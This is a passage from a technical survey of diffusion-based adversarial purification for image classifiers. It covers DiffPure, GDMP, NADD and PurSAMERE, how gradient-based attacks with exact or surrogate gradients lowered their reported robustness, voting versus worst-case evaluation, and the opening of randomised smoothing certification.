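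Their results without the initial noise show why they added it. Accuracy was 76.9% under BPDA but only 47.6% under SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from the system's outputs alone, and that gap is a sign of obfuscated gradients. With the noise, accuracy was 80.8% under SPSA and 69.7% under BPDA with EOT, while clean accuracy fell from 90.6% to 86.1%. Croce and colleagues later cut ADP's accuracy under attack from 69.7% to 33.7%. *PurSAMERE* (2026) also starts from a learned score, but purifies by searching near the input for an image with a low expected reconstruction error.

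### Diffusion models

ADP adds noise once and then removes it with a single network that doesn't take the amount of remaining noise as an input. A diffusion model learns to remove noise at every level, from almost none to enough to hide the image completely.

Its forward process adds noise in many small steps, typically 1,000. Step i shrinks the image slightly and adds a little Gaussian noise zᵢ:

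xᵢ = √(1 − βᵢ) · xᵢ₋₁ + √βᵢ · zᵢ

The small numbers βᵢ form a fixed schedule. Shrinking the image stops the overall spread of pixel values from growing as noise accumulates. A sum of Gaussian noises is itself Gaussian, so a single formula gives the result of any number of steps:

x(t) = √α(t) · x + √(1 − α(t)) · ε

Time t runs from 0 to 1, ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, and α(t) is the product of the factors (1 − βᵢ) up to time t. α(t) starts at 1, which leaves the image unchanged, and ends close to 0, where only noise remains.

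The network takes a noisy image x(t) and the time t, and learns to predict the noise ε. This is equivalent to learning the score of the noisy images, since the score is the predicted noise divided by −√(1 − α(t)). A step along the score therefore both removes noise and makes the image more probable, as *Classifier Guidance Enhances Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification by Preserving Predictive Information* (2024) points out.

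Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020), in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*, showed how to run the process backwards. They used a mathematical result from 1982, according to which the reverse of a diffusion is another diffusion that depends on the data only through the score. One reverse step is:

xᵢ₋₁ = (xᵢ + βᵢ · s(xᵢ, i)) / √(1 − βᵢ) + √βᵢ · zᵢ

Each step removes some of the estimated noise, undoes the shrinking and adds a smaller amount of fresh noise. The full sequence starts from pure noise and generates a new image. A purifier instead starts partway through, from an input with a moderate amount of noise.

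### What the reverse process returns

Bayes' rule gives the probability of each possible clean image x once the noisy image y is known. It multiplies the probability of x among clean images by the probability that the forward process would turn x into y. That process gives y a Gaussian distribution centred on √α · x, so:

p(x | y) ∝ p(x) · exp( −‖y − √α · x‖² / (2(1 − α)) )

If the score is exact, the reverse process samples its output from this distribution. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2022) derived this result for purification in *DensePure*. The factor p(x) is larger for plausible images, and the exponential is larger for images close to the noisy input. More noise flattens the exponential, so images further from the input become more likely.

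Xiao and colleagues note that the output always lies where clean images have some probability, which is also where the classifier's training data lies. But a real score network is only approximately correct, so its outputs only roughly follow the distribution of clean images.

### DiffPure

Nie and colleagues turned this into a purifier called DiffPure. *Diffusion models meet image counter-forensics* (2023) credits them as the first to purify images with both the forward and reverse processes of a pre-trained diffusion model, and adds that another group developed a very similar idea at the same time. The method has three steps:

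1. Choose a noise level t* and add the corresponding noise to the input xₐ in one go: x(t*) = √α(t*) · xₐ + √(1 − α(t*)) · ε.
2. Run the reverse process from t* back to 0. For CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues used t* = 0.1 and steps of 0.001, so the network runs 100 times.
3. Give the result to an ordinary classifier.

They supported the first step with a theorem. Let pₜ be the distribution of clean images after noise up to time t, and qₜ the same for attacked images. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how different two distributions are and is zero only if they are identical. Its rate of change is:

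d/dt KL(pₜ ‖ qₜ) = −½ · β(t) · average of ‖∇ log pₜ(x) − ∇ log qₜ(x)‖²

The right-hand side contains a square with a minus sign in front, so it can't be positive. Clean and attacked images become more alike as noise increases. Nie and colleagues conclude that at some noise level the two are close enough for the reverse process to recover a clean image.

The proof uses nothing specific to attacks, so it also shows that noise brings photographs of cats and photographs of dogs closer together. The theorem alone therefore can't identify a noise level that removes the perturbation and keeps the class.

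### The results reported in 2022

Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure with AutoAttack, averaging gradients over 20 runs. Storing every intermediate image for backpropagation would have taken too much memory, so they used the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second equation while reconstructing those images. The comparison models below are the most robust adversarially trained models in their tables with the same type of classifier and no extra training data.

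| Dataset and budget | Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | WideResNet-28-10 | 89.0% | 70.6% | 65.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | WideResNet-28-10 | 91.0% | 78.6% | 78.3% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | ResNet-50 | 67.8% | 40.9% | 37.9% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | WideResNet-50-2 | 71.2% | 44.4% | 39.3% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | DeiT-S | 73.6% | 43.2% | 35.5% |

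The robust accuracies for DiffPure come from 512 images, because the attacks took so much computation. They also depend on the quality of the gradients. Lee and Kim later computed the gradients differently and measured 46.8% instead of the 70.6% in the first row.

DiffPure's largest advantage was against types of attack absent from the adversarially trained models' training. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained on ℓ∞ perturbations kept 49.0% accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack, but only 19.2% under an ℓ2 attack with a budget of 1 and 4.8% under StAdv, which bends the image slightly instead of changing brightness values. DiffPure, using the same noise level for all three attacks, scored 70.0%, 70.9% and 55.0%. This fits the claim that a purifier trained without attacks isn't specialised to any of them, though the gradient problem may affect these figures as well.

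Nie and colleagues also tried two other ways to clean the image with the same diffusion model. Langevin steps, which use the score only for noise-free images, gave 38.5% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. A deterministic version of the reverse process gave 39.9%, compared with 70.6% for the random version, although the deterministic version had slightly higher clean accuracy. They suggested that randomness makes the system harder to attack. But much of the 31-point gap might come from randomness making the attacker's gradients less accurate, and this experiment can't separate the two explanations.

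DiffPure is slow. On one graphics processor, classifying a CIFAR-10 image took 0.055 seconds without purification and 10.6 seconds with it. Nie and colleagues also found that diffusion models are sensitive to colour, so DiffPure doesn't help against corruptions that change an image's colours.

### How much of the perturbation the noise hides

The usual schedule for CIFAR-10, which Lee and Kim also used, raises β steadily from 0.0001 to 0.02 over 1,000 steps. At t* = 0.1, or 100 steps, α is about 0.90 and the standard deviation of the noise, √(1 − α), is about 0.32. Diffusion models usually rescale pixel values to between −1 and 1, which doubles a perturbation of 8/255 to 0.063. The forward process then shrinks it to 0.059. The standard deviation of the noise in each pixel value is therefore more than five times the size of the perturbation.

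Across the whole image, however, the perturbation is much larger than the noise along the same direction. A perturbation of 0.059 in each of 3,072 values has a Euclidean length of 0.059 × √3,072, or about 3.3. Random noise spreads over all directions, so its standard deviation along the direction of the perturbation is still only 0.32. The noisy versions of the clean and attacked images are therefore centred about ten standard deviations apart. Someone who had both originals could tell which one a noisy image came from, with an error rate below one in a million.

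For example, the noise typically moves the score of the linear cat classifier from the start of the report by about 0.09 in either direction, while the slightly shrunk perturbation still lowers it by 0.91. Adding noise alone would therefore almost never restore the label.

The theorem compares whole collections of images, which may overlap more than a single pair does. Even so, the noise brings the collections closer without making them indistinguishable, so the reverse process has to do most of the purification. The attacked image is itself a possible output of that process. In the formula from Bayes' rule, its closeness to the noisy input favours it over the clean original by a factor of about e⁵² on average at this noise level (half the square of 10.2 is 52). The clean image is the more likely output only if the model assigns it a probability higher by an even larger factor.

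A factor of e⁵² spread over 3,072 values is only about 1.02 per value. Most perturbations look like faint static, and a good model of photographs could easily assign them probabilities that much lower. PixelCNN assigns lower probabilities to attacked images, which is consistent with this. But an attacker who knows the purifier can look for perturbations to which the model assigns high probability, and the theorem doesn't rule them out.

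### Choosing the noise level

With more noise, a clean image and its attacked copy become harder to tell apart, but less of the image survives. For the same schedule and a perturbation of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the formulas give:

| Forward steps | Fraction of the image's contrast kept (√α) | Noise deviation | Gap between clean and attacked image, in noise deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.99 | 0.11 | 32 |
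| 100 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 10 |
| 200 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 5 |
| 300 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 3 |

A useful range of noise levels exists because different photographs are much further apart than a photograph and its attacked copy. Yoon and colleagues set their noise from the median distance between CIFAR-10 images, which is 0.25 per value, or eight times a perturbation of 8/255. At 300 steps, two typical photographs would still be more than 20 standard deviations of the noise apart. But the difference between a cat and a dog can be much smaller than the difference between two whole photographs, so accuracy suffers well before 300 steps.

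Nie and colleagues proved a limit on how far the purified image x̂ can be from the clean image x. If the score stays below a fixed size, then with high probability:

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ + √((1 − α)/α) · C + ½ · log(1/α) · Cₛ

Here δ is the perturbation, C depends mainly on the number of pixels, and Cₛ on the limit for the score. The last two terms grow with the noise, which favors a small t*. But the bound is smallest at t* = 0, where the purifier returns the attacked image, so it gives no reason to add noise at all. The bound is also loose, since at t* = 0.1 on CIFAR-10 the second term alone is about 27, while the perturbation has a length of about 3.5.

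Researchers find the noise level by experiment. Nie and colleagues saw clean accuracy fall steadily as t* increased, while robust accuracy first rose and then fell. The best level depended on the attack. For their main CIFAR-10 results they used 0.1 against ℓ∞ perturbations and 0.075 against ℓ2 perturbations, and they used 0.15 against StAdv. On CelebA-HQ, a set of larger photographs of faces, they used levels up to 0.5 against a perturbation budget of 16/255. The classifier only had to recognise a single attribute in these photographs, and robust accuracy was 90.6% for recognising glasses. For recognising a smile, raising t* from 0.4 to 0.5 increased robust accuracy from 55.7% to 59.1% but lowered clean accuracy from 89.8% to 87.6%.

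Lee and Kim varied the forward process from 30 to 300 steps on CIFAR-10, using a PGD attack that backpropagates directly through the denoising steps. Clean accuracy again fell as the number of steps increased. Robust accuracy rose until about 200 steps, twice the number used for DiffPure's main result, and then declined. Between 100 and 200 forward steps, it rose from 44.8% to 50.4% with random reverse steps and from 37.2% to 51.3% with deterministic ones, so randomness in the reverse steps mattered much less when more noise was added first.

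Lee and Kim used only five denoising steps in this experiment, so the comparison with DiffPure is rough. Still, a noise level that looks best under one attack may be too low for a stronger one. A defender who tunes t* against a weak attack will tend to choose too little noise, because weak attacks are easy to remove and adding more noise lowers clean accuracy.

### Purifying repeatedly and steering the output

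Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification*, tried to reduce this trade-off in two ways. The first was to have their purifier, GDMP, clean the image several times with a little noise instead of once with a lot, so that a perturbation that survives one round may be removed in the next. On CIFAR-10 they used four rounds of 36 steps against transfer attacks and two rounds of 50 against adaptive ones. Too many rounds lower accuracy, since each one moves the image a little further from the original. Lee and Kim later varied the noise between rounds, using four rounds of 30 steps, two of 50 and two of 125. Under their own attack, this gave 55.8% robust accuracy, compared with 46.8% for DiffPure.

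GDMP's other change is guidance, which steers the reverse process back towards the input. The purifier doesn't have the clean image, but the attacked one differs from it by at most a few brightness steps per value, so it can serve as a reference. Each reverse step normally draws the next image from a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and variance Σ. GDMP shifts the mean:

μ → μ − s · Σ · ∇D(xₜ, xₐ,ₜ)

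D measures the distance between the current image xₜ and xₐ,ₜ, the attacked image with the same amount of noise added. Wang and colleagues used either the mean squared difference between pixels or SSIM, a measure of structural similarity. The scale s sets the strength of the pull. If it is too weak, the output drifts away from the original, and if it is too strong, the perturbation comes back.

The guidance strength s is therefore proportional to the ratio of noise to perturbation at each step. Early in the reverse process, noise covers most of the perturbation in the reference image, so strong guidance restores mainly the image's content. Near the end, the perturbation is exposed, and the guidance has to be weak to avoid restoring it too. With 36 steps, the guidance is about thirteen times as strong at the start of the reverse process as at the end.

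On CIFAR-10, GDMP had 93.5% accuracy on clean images. Under a transfer attack at 8/255, guidance raised robust accuracy only from 88.7% to 90.1%, so most of the protection came from the repeated purification. Under BPDA with EOT, GDMP's robust accuracy was 79.6%. On ImageNet, its accuracy was 73.7% on clean images and 70.9% under a transfer attack at 4/255.

Guidance partly works against purification because it steers the result towards an image that contains the attack. Making s smaller near the end reduces this effect but doesn't eliminate it, and transfer attacks don't exploit it. When Lee and Kim attacked GDMP using gradients through a shortened version of its denoising process, robust accuracy was 38.4% without guidance, 24.1% with guidance by squared difference and 6.9% with guidance by SSIM. Clean accuracy rose in the same order, from 87.7% to 90.0% to 93.8%.

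## How robust diffusion purifiers are when tested with accurate gradients

An attacker who knows the purifier needs the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the original pixels. With a diffusion purifier, this gradient must pass back through every denoising step. The high robust accuracies reported in 2022 were measured with attacks that approximated this gradient poorly, and attacks with better approximations lowered them considerably.

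### Why the gradient is hard to compute

Each of DiffPure's 100 denoising steps on CIFAR-10 runs a network with tens of layers, so the purifier and classifier together form a chain of thousands of layers. In *DiffAttack*, Kang, Song and Li (2023) describe three obstacles that this depth creates.

The most immediate obstacle is memory. Backpropagation uses the intermediate results of every layer, so the memory it needs grows in proportion to the number of denoising steps. One earlier group had stored all of these results and attacked a purifier with only 14 steps. Kang and colleagues tried the same approach and could not reach 30 steps. The other two obstacles, the depth of the chain and the fresh noise in each run, had already obscured the gradients of earlier purifiers.

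The adjoint method of Nie and colleagues reconstructs the intermediate images instead of storing them. The resulting gradient is exact in theory, but in practice the reconstruction relies on a numerical solver. Small solver errors change the intermediate images slightly, so the gradient is computed from images that differ from those the purifier produced.

Lee and Kim used SODEF, a defence that contains a numerical solver but no diffusion model, to show how misleading adjoint gradients can be. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 57.8% when measured with adjoint gradients, higher than the 53.7% of the same classifier without the defence. With direct backpropagation, its accuracy was 49.3%, so the defence had made the classifier less robust.

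Lee and Kim proposed attacking diffusion purifiers through a surrogate process that removes the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, for instance 10 steps of 0.01 instead of 100 steps of 0.001. Ten steps fit into memory, so the attacker can backpropagate through all of them. This gives the correct gradient for the shortened purifier, which approximates the gradient for the real one. The attacker then tests the finished image on the full purifier.

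Kang and colleagues obtained the gradient without shortening anything, using a technique known as checkpointing:

1. Run the purifier forwards and store only the image after each step. For CIFAR-10, 100 such images contain about 307,000 numbers, which is very little.
2. Rerun the last denoising step from its stored input, this time keeping the results of all its layers.
3. Backpropagate through that step and delete the layer results.
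4. Do the same for the step before it, and continue back to the original input.

If xₜ is the image with t denoising steps still to go, the chain rule links each step to the next:

∂L/∂xₜ₊₁ = ∂L/∂xₜ · ∂xₜ/∂xₜ₊₁

The computer holds only one step's layers at a time, so memory use stays almost constant, even for 1,000 steps. However, it has to run the purifier forwards a second time.

### What better gradients did to the results

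Lee and Kim attacked CIFAR-10 purifiers with 200 steps of PGD, limiting perturbations to 8/255 and averaging each gradient over 20 runs. DiffPure's robust accuracy was 74.4% when the attack used adjoint gradients and 46.8% when it used surrogate gradients. The robust accuracy of GDMP, a guided purifier, fell from 75.6% under BPDA to 24.1% under this attack.

BPDA was the weakest of the gradient methods against DiffPure, leaving its accuracy at 81.5%. It also greatly overestimated the robustness of DISCO, a purifier that doesn't use diffusion, whose accuracy was 47.2% under BPDA but 0% under an attack with direct gradients. AutoAttack left DiffPure at 63.6%, about 17 points higher than PGD did. Lee and Kim therefore recommend PGD with averaging, using direct backpropagation where memory allows and the surrogate process where it doesn't.

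Kang and colleagues also changed the attacker's objective. Their attack, DiffAttack, adds a second term to the usual classification loss:

L = L_class + λ · average over t of [ w(t) · d(xₜ, xₜ′) ]

Here xₜ is the image at noise level t while the purifier is adding noise, and xₜ′ is the image at the same level while it is removing noise. The distance d between them is small if the purifier closely retraces its steps. The attack tries to push the output away from the clean image by increasing d. This term also gives the attacker gradients from the middle of the chain, which pass through fewer layers. The weights w(t) and λ set the term's strength.

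DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 70.6% under AutoAttack with adjoint gradients and 46.9% under DiffAttack. On ImageNet, at 4/255 with a ResNet-50 classifier, the same change of attack lowered it from 40.9% to 28.1%. DiffAttack uses both a new loss and better gradients, so these comparisons don't separate their effects.

*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) later ran the standard AutoAttack with exact gradients and only ten steps, and DiffPure kept 48.1% accuracy. DiffAttack's extra loss term can therefore explain very little of its success. Three groups using different methods had now measured 47% to 48% for DiffPure with one purification per image.

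### What the attack changes

In *DiffBreak* (NeurIPS 2025), Kassis and colleagues prove that an ordinary gradient attack changes which images a diffusion purifier produces. This result also challenges the main argument for diffusion purification, which is that the purifier returns natural images whatever the attacker does, so an attack can succeed only if it survives purification and fools the classifier.

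The proof starts with the attacker's objective, the probability Q that the purified image receives a wrong label. A path is the whole sequence of images from the noisy input to the output. Because the purifier draws random noise, one input x can lead to many paths, and Q adds up over all of them:

Q(x) = ∫ P(wrong label | output) · p(path | x) d(path)

Once the output is known, the classifier's verdict no longer depends on x. Only the probabilities of the paths do, so the gradient is:

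∇Q(x) = ∫ P(wrong label | output) · ∇ₓ p(path | x) d(path)

Following this gradient makes paths that end in a wrong label more likely. Suppose 100 purifications of a cat photograph produce 95 images that the classifier labels "cat" and 5 that it labels "dog". A successful attack might raise the number labeled "dog" to 60. The increase comes from the purifier producing such images more often, since the classifier still labels any given image the same way.

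The last part of the proof shows that attackers were already computing this gradient. All the randomness comes from noise that the purifier draws independently of x, so the gradient of Q is the same averaged gradient that EOT estimates from N runs, with variance proportional to 1/N. PGD with EOT therefore needs no special loss term to influence the purifier.

Kassis and colleagues describe the attacker as implicitly optimising the score network's parameters at each step. The stored weights don't change, but the attacker changes the images the network receives and therefore the directions in which the network moves them. The derivation relies only on smoothness, so it holds for any differentiable randomised purifier, even one with a perfect score network. It shows that an attacker can influence the purifier's output, but how far a budget of 8/255 shifts that output has to be measured by experiment.

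### Errors in the gradient code

Checkpointing is easy to get slightly wrong, and Kassis and colleagues found problems in all the earlier implementations they examined. Their own software addresses five:

- Earlier attacks usually averaged 10 to 20 purifications per gradient. The estimates became steadier up to about 64, and the new code can process 128 at once.
- A common software library stores the time variable in a different number format from the one the recomputation used. The two passes then called the score network at slightly different times. On a test image with DiffPure's usual 100 steps, the accumulated error was as large as the gradient itself.
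- The recomputation has to reuse the noise of the forward run. This matters little for DiffPure, whose noise cancels out of the gradient, but it can matter for guided purifiers.
- GDMP's guidance gives the attacker a second route from the input to the output. The guidance is itself a gradient, so following this route requires second derivatives, and standard software discards them by default.
- The code for DiffHammer, an attack from 2024, purified images in small steps but computed gradients as if it had taken large ones. Kassis and colleagues trace this to a faulty version of Lee and Kim's surrogate process.

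With these corrections and a single purification of each finished image, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 48.1%, compared with 62.1% under an earlier attack that also used checkpointing. Lee and Kim's surrogate process, when correctly implemented, had already given 48.3%, so their shortcut weakened the attack very little. It weakened the attack on GDMP more, since exact gradients that included the guidance lowered robust accuracy from 24.5% to 19.5%.

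### One purification or many

Testing a purifier with only one run per attacked image gives a noisy result, because the same image may be classified correctly in one run and wrongly in the next. It also covers only the case where the attacker gets a single attempt.

DiffHammer proposes a stricter measure, worst-case robustness, which counts an image as robust only if the classifier labels it correctly after each of N purifications. It usually sets N to 10, on the grounds that a login system, for example, would block a user after about ten failures. Kassis and colleagues object that a spam filter typically keeps no such count, so a sender can try as often as necessary. They propose that the defender instead purify each image several times and take a majority vote.

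The two rules can give very different results for the same purifier. Suppose each purification of an image leads to the right label with probability 0.9, independently of the others. All ten are right with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, so the worst-case rule will usually count the image as a failure. Even if a tie counts as an error, a majority vote fails only when at least five of the ten are wrong, which happens with probability of about 0.0016.

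Voting helps only while the correct label is the most likely one. If an attack lowers the probability of the correct label to 0.4, a single purification is right 40% of the time, but the chance that at least six out of ten are right is only 17%. To make the vote wrong, the attacker has to find a perturbation that works for most draws of noise, whereas under the worst-case rule it only has to work for one.

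Kassis and colleagues applied both rules to 256 CIFAR-10 images, using AutoAttack with exact gradients at 8/255 and up to 100 steps. With ten purifications, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 17.2% under the worst-case rule and 39.5% under majority vote, while GDMP's was 7.0% and 16.8%. On ImageNet at 4/255, with eight purifications and a WideResNet-50-2 classifier, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 12.1% and 29.7%.

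This worst-case test is harsher than ten attempts with one finished image. It purifies the image ten times after every attack step and stops at the first error, so up to 1,000 purifications of a gradually changing image have to succeed. Kassis and colleagues measured clean accuracy for this test with a single purification (89.1% for DiffPure). In the example above, repetition alone reduced the success rate from 90% to 35% without any change to the image, and their figures aren't enough to determine how much of the real drop comes from repetition. Majority voting avoids this problem because the same rule applies to clean and attacked images. For an attacker with only one attempt, the relevant figure is the average success rate over many purifications, which Kassis and colleagues consider too unreliable as a measure for deployment.

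Both purifiers were more accurate when the defender took a vote over more purifications of each image, even though the attacker also averaged over more runs. DiffPure's accuracy rose from 35.2% with one purification to 39.5% with ten and 47.7% with 128, while the time to purify an image rose from 5.3 to 26.5 seconds. GDMP's accuracy rose from 8.6% to 32.8%.

Kassis and colleagues also reran the two specialised attacks with corrected gradients. DiffHammer concentrates on the purification paths it identifies as vulnerable, on the theory that the others supply misleading gradients. Against DiffPure with majority voting, it reduced accuracy to 38.3%, while DiffAttack and the plain attack both reduced it to 39.5%, a difference of three images. On ImageNet, DiffAttack was over nine points weaker than the plain attack. DiffHammer did better in the worst-case test on DiffPure, reducing accuracy to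 10.2%, compared with 17.2% for the plain attack. Kassis and colleagues attribute this gap to chance, but 18 of 256 images is a large difference for chance alone to explain.

### Smooth perturbations

Ordinary attacks change each pixel value separately and tend to produce fine static. Kassis and colleagues adapted a method for removing watermarks that instead produces smooth changes across neighbouring pixels. It passes the image through a chain of filters, each of which replaces a pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. The attacker optimises a separate set of weights for every pixel, together with a direct change δ to the image:

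minimise over F and δ: loss(F(x + δ)) + c · max( LPIPS(x, F(x + δ)) − 0.05, 0 )

F stands for the filters. The loss is low when the purified image receives a wrong label. LPIPS approximates how different two images look to people by comparing them through the internal features of a neural network. The second term is zero while the change stays below 0.05, a level that earlier work had found hard to notice.

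This attack defeated majority voting almost completely. On CIFAR-10, with 128 votes, DiffPure's accuracy fell to 2.7% or 3.1%, depending on the classifier, and GDMP's fell to at most 0.4%. On ImageNet, with eight votes, no combination of purifier and classifier exceeded 0.4%.

Smooth changes survive purification better than pixel-by-pixel ones, more likely because of the denoising than the added noise. A slight change in shading is far more plausible in a photograph than static is, so a diffusion model is less likely to remove it. Kassis and colleagues attribute the difference to the noise, which they say masks pixel-by-pixel changes more easily, but Gaussian noise hides all patterns of the same Euclidean length equally well.

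These results aren't comparable with those at 8/255, because the perceptual limit allows larger changes to individual pixels. They also don't show that purifiers are especially weak, since the same attack reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier to 0.78%. Kassis and colleagues label that result "DiffPure", which suggests that the classifier was given purified images, so even the two defences together seem to have failed.

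### A purifier that starts from pure noise

MimicDiffusion, a purifier from 2024, goes further than GDMP by generating a new image from pure noise and using the input only as guidance, so that the content can carry over without the perturbation. Its reported robust accuracies on CIFAR-10, 92.7% and 92.3% with two classifiers, are higher than those of any other purifier in this section.

In MimicDiffusion, the input affects the output only through the guidance, so an attacker's gradient must pass through it. This requires second derivatives, which standard software drops, so the original evaluation had no meaningful gradient. Kassis and colleagues restored the gradient and ran AutoAttack at 8/255 with 128 purifications. Worst-case accuracy was 2.7% and 4.3%, and majority-vote accuracy was 25.8% and 27.7%. DiffPure, a simpler method, had kept 47.7% under the same vote.

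### How much of the robustness is randomness

Liu and colleagues proposed in 2025 that diffusion purification is robust mainly because its randomness hides the classifier's weak points from the attacker. They tested this by letting the attacker know every random number in advance. *PurSAMERE* quotes their results for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Robust accuracy was 16.8% with random reverse steps and 5.0% with deterministic ones, while clean accuracy was 85.9% and 88.4%, respectively. Additional training of the diffusion model raised robust accuracy to 39.2% with deterministic steps but only to 17.1% with random ones.

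This attacker is stronger than most real ones, because a defender can draw fresh random numbers for each image and keep them secret. The test still shows that a fixed purification path offers little protection.

Randomness can hinder an attacker in two ways. It makes gradients noisy, a form of obfuscation that averaging can overcome. It also forces the attacker to find one perturbation that works for many draws of noise, and averaging doesn't remove that constraint. The attack behind DiffPure's 47.7% with 128 votes averaged 128 runs per gradient, so noisy gradients can hardly account for all of that result. Kassis and colleagues also attribute the remaining resistance to attacks at 8/255 to randomness, and they reject the explanation that the purifier returns attacked images to the region of natural ones.

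### Two purifiers from 2026

Nguyen and colleagues kept the randomness and added more. Their purifier, NADD, uses much more noise than DiffPure and corrects the image during the early reverse steps to keep it from drifting away. The correction pulls the image towards a target, which is the input plus a random vector whose length lies between a minimum and a maximum. The output should therefore land in a ring around the input, close enough to keep the class but not so close that it restores the perturbation. The pull weakens as the noise decreases and stops before the end. When Nguyen and colleagues left it on until the end, robust accuracy was close to zero because the purifier restored the perturbation.

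NADD needs at most 38 time steps, few enough to compute full gradients. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it kept 59.5% accuracy under PGD with averaging, compared with 55.8% for Lee and Kim's multi-round purifier. Its clean accuracy was 90.2%. On ImageNet at 4/255, NADD kept 44.2% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 42.2% for Lee and Kim's purifier and 39.1% for the best of four adversarially trained models.

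The ImageNet figure probably overstates NADD's robustness. On CIFAR-10, NADD's accuracy was 71.1% under AutoAttack, almost 12 points higher than under PGD. NADD has been tested against attacks that use full gradients and averaging, but its main experiments don't include smooth perturbations or repeated purification with a worst-case or majority rule.

*PurSAMERE* removes the randomness. The expected reconstruction error that its search minimises is:

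R(x) = average over noise z of ‖z + σ · s(x + σz)‖²

The score network s receives the image with added noise z and estimates that noise. The error is the difference between z and the estimate, and it tends to be low near local peaks of the image's probability. The search moves through 232 noise levels, from large to small, and is biased towards images whose neighbours also have a low error. The random numbers are fixed, so the same input always gives the same output. The classifier trains on both the original and the purified images.

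On CIFAR-10 with perturbations of 8/255, PurSAMERE had 69.1% accuracy under a 20-step BPDA attack and 85.7% on clean images. A smaller search radius raised clean accuracy to 91.2% but lowered accuracy under attack to 48.2%. PurSAMERE purifies a given image the same way every time, so an attacker gains nothing from repeated attempts, and the worst-case rule and the majority vote would give the same accuracy as a single run.

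The weakness in PurSAMERE's evaluation is that all the reported attacks on the full system used BPDA and treated the purifier as if it returned its input unchanged. Against DiffPure, this approximation gave a robust accuracy 35 points higher than the surrogate process did. The approximation is also doubtful for PurSAMERE because the purifier may move an image by a Euclidean distance of up to 3, while a perturbation of 8/255 has a length of at most 1.7. Until someone attacks PurSAMERE with exact gradients, AutoAttack or smooth perturbations, 69.1% is only an upper bound on its robust accuracy, and possibly a loose one.

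The table lists the main figures. They come from different classifiers and test images, so even rows with the same attack, budget and protocol are only roughly comparable. Budgets given as fractions are ℓ∞ limits.

| Purifier and dataset | Attack | Budget | Protocol | Robust accuracy | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, CIFAR-10 | PGD, adjoint gradients | 8/255 | One purification | 74.4% | Lee and Kim |
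| DiffPure, CIFAR-10 | PGD, surrogate gradients | 8/255 | One purification | 46.8% | Lee and Kim |
| DiffPure, CIFAR-10 | DiffAttack | 8/255 | One purification | 46.9% | Kang and colleagues |
| DiffPure, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack, exact gradients | 8/255 | Worst of 10 | 17.2% | Kassis and colleagues |
| DiffPure, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack, exact gradients | 8/255 | Majority of 10 | 39.5% | Kassis and colleagues |
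| DiffPure, CIFAR-10 | Smooth perturbations | LPIPS 0.05 | Majority of 128 | 2.7% to 3.1% | Kassis and colleagues |
| DiffPure, ImageNet | AutoAttack, exact gradients | 4/255 | Majority of 8 | 29.7% | Kassis and colleagues |
| GDMP, CIFAR-10 | BPDA | 8/255 | One purification | 75.6% | Lee and Kim |
| GDMP, CIFAR-10 | PGD, surrogate gradients | 8/255 | One purification | 24.1% | Lee and Kim |
| GDMP, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack, exact gradients | 8/255 | Majority of 10 | 16.8% | Kassis and colleagues |
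| MimicDiffusion, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack, exact gradients | 8/255 | Majority of 128 | 25.8% to 27.7% | Kassis and colleagues |
| NADD, CIFAR-10 | PGD, full gradients | 8/255 | One purification | 59.5% | Nguyen and colleagues |
| NADD, ImageNet | AutoAttack | 4/255 | One purification | 44.2% | Nguyen and colleagues |
| PurSAMERE, CIFAR-10 | PGD with BPDA | 8/255 | Deterministic | 69.1% | *PurSAMERE* |

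### Attacks that carry over to other purifiers

All these attackers knew which purifier they faced. Kassis and colleagues suggest that defenders might keep part of the purification process private so that attackers can't compute gradients for it.

A July 2026 result makes this less promising. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) computed attacks on one simple diffusion purifier with three denoising steps, using 40 steps of PGD and averaging over five runs. They then tested the same attacked images on eight other purifiers, including blurring, JPEG compression, DiffPure and MimicDiffusion. At 4/255, an average of 80.4% of the attacks succeeded on ImageNet-type photographs that every system had classified correctly before the attack.

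The average includes simple filters that are easy to defeat, and all the systems shared one undefended classifier, which the attacker knew. But the attacker needed no gradients from the target purifier and no attempts against it. Perturbations computed on weak purifiers transferred poorly to stronger diffusion-based ones, so it mattered which purifier was attacked first. Wang, Zheng and colleagues attribute the transfer to overlap in the parts of an image that different purifiers leave sensitive to small changes. If that overlap is common, a private purifier protects its owner only to the extent that it differs from the public ones an attacker can practise on.

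## Guarantees from denoising and voting

The robust accuracies reported so far are all upper bounds, whereas randomised smoothing provides a lower bound. For each image, it gives a distance within which no perturbation can change the label, whatever attack produces it. The method needs a classifier that stays accurate under random noise, and adding a denoiser to an ordinary classifier can produce one.

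### The certified radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier f and build a smoothed classifier g. To label an image x, g adds random noise to it many times, lets f classify each noisy copy, and returns the most common label:

g(x) = the label c that maximises P( f(x + ε) = c ), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

The noise ε is Gaussian and independent for each pixel value, with standard deviation σ on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Let pA be the probability that f gives a noisy copy the most common label, and pB the probability of the runner-up. Then g returns the same label for every image closer to x than the certified radius R, measured as Euclidean distance:

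R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB) )

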